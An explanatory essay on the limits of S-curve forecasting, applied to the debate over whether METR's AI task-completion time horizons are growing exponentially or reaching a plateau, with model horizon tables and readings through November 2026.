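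Fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues report that they usually place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits. In July 2020, for example, one such model predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections, but the count had passed ten times that by the following year. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound.

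*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared how well S-curves and ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates from recent values and changes, forecast the number of scientific papers in technical fields. The two were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a few emerging ones the S-curve's percentage error was around a hundred times its usual size. Paper counts are only a proxy for technical progress, but the failures occurred in fields with little history, as the theory predicts.

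S-curves are more useful when the ceiling comes from outside the data. For example, no lamp can exceed 683 lumens per watt, and no more than 100 percent of households can own a telephone. With the ceiling K fixed, early data can determine the midpoint t0. But the forecaster must be sure that the ceiling is real. The lithography experts of 1977 derived theirs from sound physics, and lithography later surpassed it.

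### A ceiling for one method

Even a correct estimate of the ceiling applies only to the method that produced the data. In the opening example of three successive designs, a curve fitted to design A's data could have been used to predict that design's ceiling, but not the arrival of design B.

Oil production shows the same problem. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert fitted a bell-shaped curve to American oil output and predicted a peak around 1970. Output peaked in 1970 and declined for most of the next four decades. Then producers combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, and by 2018 annual output was above the 1970 level. Hubbert's forecast was good for conventional wells, but his data contained no information about how much oil fracturing would release from shale.

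The two problems are hard to tell apart while a technology is still improving. If performance passes a predicted ceiling, the analyst may have underestimated the old method's limit, or a new method may have arrived. Both explanations are possible in a dispute over AI that began in early 2026.

### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

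chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR results relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two numbers imply a b of about 0.8 and a 26 percent chance of success on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the time the model spends on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

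METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which means exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the estimation method doesn't build in exponential growth.

The doubling time depends on the period measured. The original paper put it at about seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives later values from METR's results file of 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. The second implies about sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimates 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or more than tenfold growth a year.

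Multiplying a task's length by ten doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no existing scale can settle whether AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall". METR's trend therefore describes only task lengths, and progress that follows an S-curve when measured in hours might not follow one on another scale.

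METR considered fitting a logistic curve to AI models' time horizons over time but decided against it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this was because METR had seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data could produce very different ceilings.

### The case for a plateau

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that the same data supported a plateau about equally well. METR's original paper had reported that a logistic curve would place the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to data from 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

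The choice of error measure helps explain why the two answers differ so much. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR's trend line minimises the squared error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true horizon for both GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes). The two errors count equally on a logarithmic scale, but in minutes the squared errors are 16 and 18,769, so the error on GPT-5 counts more than a thousand times as much.

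Fitting the raw horizons therefore gives almost no weight to the years in which they grew from seconds to minutes, and the five models released in 2025 largely determine the curve. Many curves look nearly straight over such a short period, and the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight too.

The logarithmic scale also suits the measurements better. In a January note, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which is a constant error on a logarithmic scale. A fit to raw horizons treats an error of 30 minutes as equally likely for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who mainly wants to predict the number of hours could still prefer a raw fit, but would be relying on very few models.

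The single curve fits the raw horizons closely. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical miss is about 5 minutes rather than 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR did not choose its line to minimise that error. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

Their main proposal has two parts:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

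Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ1 and γ2 set the size of each contribution. In this model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the inflection point of the single curve. That date was still in the future when Ge and colleagues wrote, so the data could hardly constrain the ceiling for reasoning. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and did not claim that their own forecast was rigorous.

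### Testing the single curve

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling of the single curve can be estimated by doubling the values for models released around June 2025. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, and the table shows which suite each estimate used.

| Model | Date | Task suite | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Old | 1 h 32 min |
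| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Old | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Old | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | New | about 3 h |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | New | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | New | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | New | at least 16 h |

A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 gives about 103 minutes on 6 June 2025, so the implied ceiling is about 3.4 hours. Even if the curve had already reached GPT-5's value by that date, the ceiling would be only 4.6 hours.

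The change of task suite raises the ceiling somewhat. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks and found that most results stayed within the old margins of error. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. The same proportional increase would raise the ceiling to about 4.5 hours, or slightly over 5 hours if METR rounded down its new value for GPT-5.

The newer models are above the implied ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so that model's true horizon might be no higher than the ceiling. GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview make it less likely that measurement error explains the gap. There was also an early warning on the old suite. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and according to the January note, the model's true horizon could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours,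 although the margin of error extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that the best models fail, so it is hard to say how far above the ceiling Mythos Preview is. A more serious worry is that the lengths assigned to the long tasks may be wrong, since METR often had to estimate them when nobody had been timed. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of method, after it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons.

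In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. That could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 5. But an error affecting all tasks would also lower the implied ceiling, so the ceiling would hold only if the error were concentrated in the long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested.

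Models most likely passed the single curve's ceiling within months of its publication. METR's original exponential was also too low. Starting from 3 hours for GPT-5, a doubling time of seven months gives about 5.4 hours six months later, when Opus 4.6 appeared. A doubling time of 129 days gives 8 hours, which is closer to the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and well within its margin of error.

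These readings hardly test the two-part model, because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and levels off only afterwards. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four paths of ability to METR's results. All four described the existing data about equally well but gave very different dates for longer tasks, so the data provided little evidence about such a divergence.

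| Path of ability | Expected date for one-month tasks | Expected date for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

### Readings from November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a new assessment that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons continued to grow exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that a computer can't check. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse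 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An earlier METR report, which covered only Anthropic, also found no plateau. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such results exaggerate progress on real work. Using data released by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that the longest research tasks models can complete with 80 percent success inside those companies take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Naam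 adjusted OpenAI's numbers himself, and four months is a short period, but progress on real work could slow even while growth on METR's tasks remains exponential.

None of these readings rules out the two-part model. Its reasoning curve is logistic and gains the most hours per month at its inflection point in June 2026, so a plateau would become visible only later.

### If the exponential is a chain of breakthroughs

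Ge and colleagues' stronger argument doesn't depend on a fitted ceiling. If pre-training and reasoning training level off one after the other, the exponential, like an envelope curve, lasts only as long as new methods keep arriving. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore implicitly predicting further breakthroughs of similar size.

They support this with a theorem about the product of k logistic curves with equally spaced inflection points. Long before its inflection point, each curve grows like e^x, where x is time in suitable units, so the product at first grows like e^(kx), an exponential growth rate of k. Each time a curve levels off, that rate falls by about 1. With three widely spaced curves, the rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, and then close to zero. After the last inflection point, the product is always between a quarter of its ceiling and the full ceiling.

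The theorem explains how several S-curves multiplied together can produce a long period of rapid growth, but it doesn't match METR's record. The growth rate of such a product can only fall, whereas METR's horizons have doubled faster since about 2024. The mismatch arises because the theorem describes how a fixed set of methods runs out, with every method contributing to growth from the beginning. In the two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted, reasoning contributes nothing until developers introduce it, so growth can speed up at that point.

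The risk of extending the line depends on how many methods are in the chain. If there have been only two large ones since 2019, one method has successfully taken over from another only once, which is very little evidence that the next will come in time. If progress combines dozens of smaller improvements in data, algorithms and training, one of them can level off without much effect on the total, as with the cost of solar panels. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their two components could be divided further, but AI companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to divide them.

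*METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown on a specific mechanism instead of the shape of a curve. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. If it started at 1 percent of a training budget, two tenfold increases would use the whole budget, and after that it could grow no faster than the budget itself. The post therefore forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, and in one of its scenarios the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

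That would slow growth without imposing a ceiling, and the change would take time to detect. Six months after a switch from 3.5-month to seven-month doublings, the horizon would be 1.8 times shorter than under the faster trend, a gap within METR's usual error for a single model. After a year it would be 3.3 times shorter.
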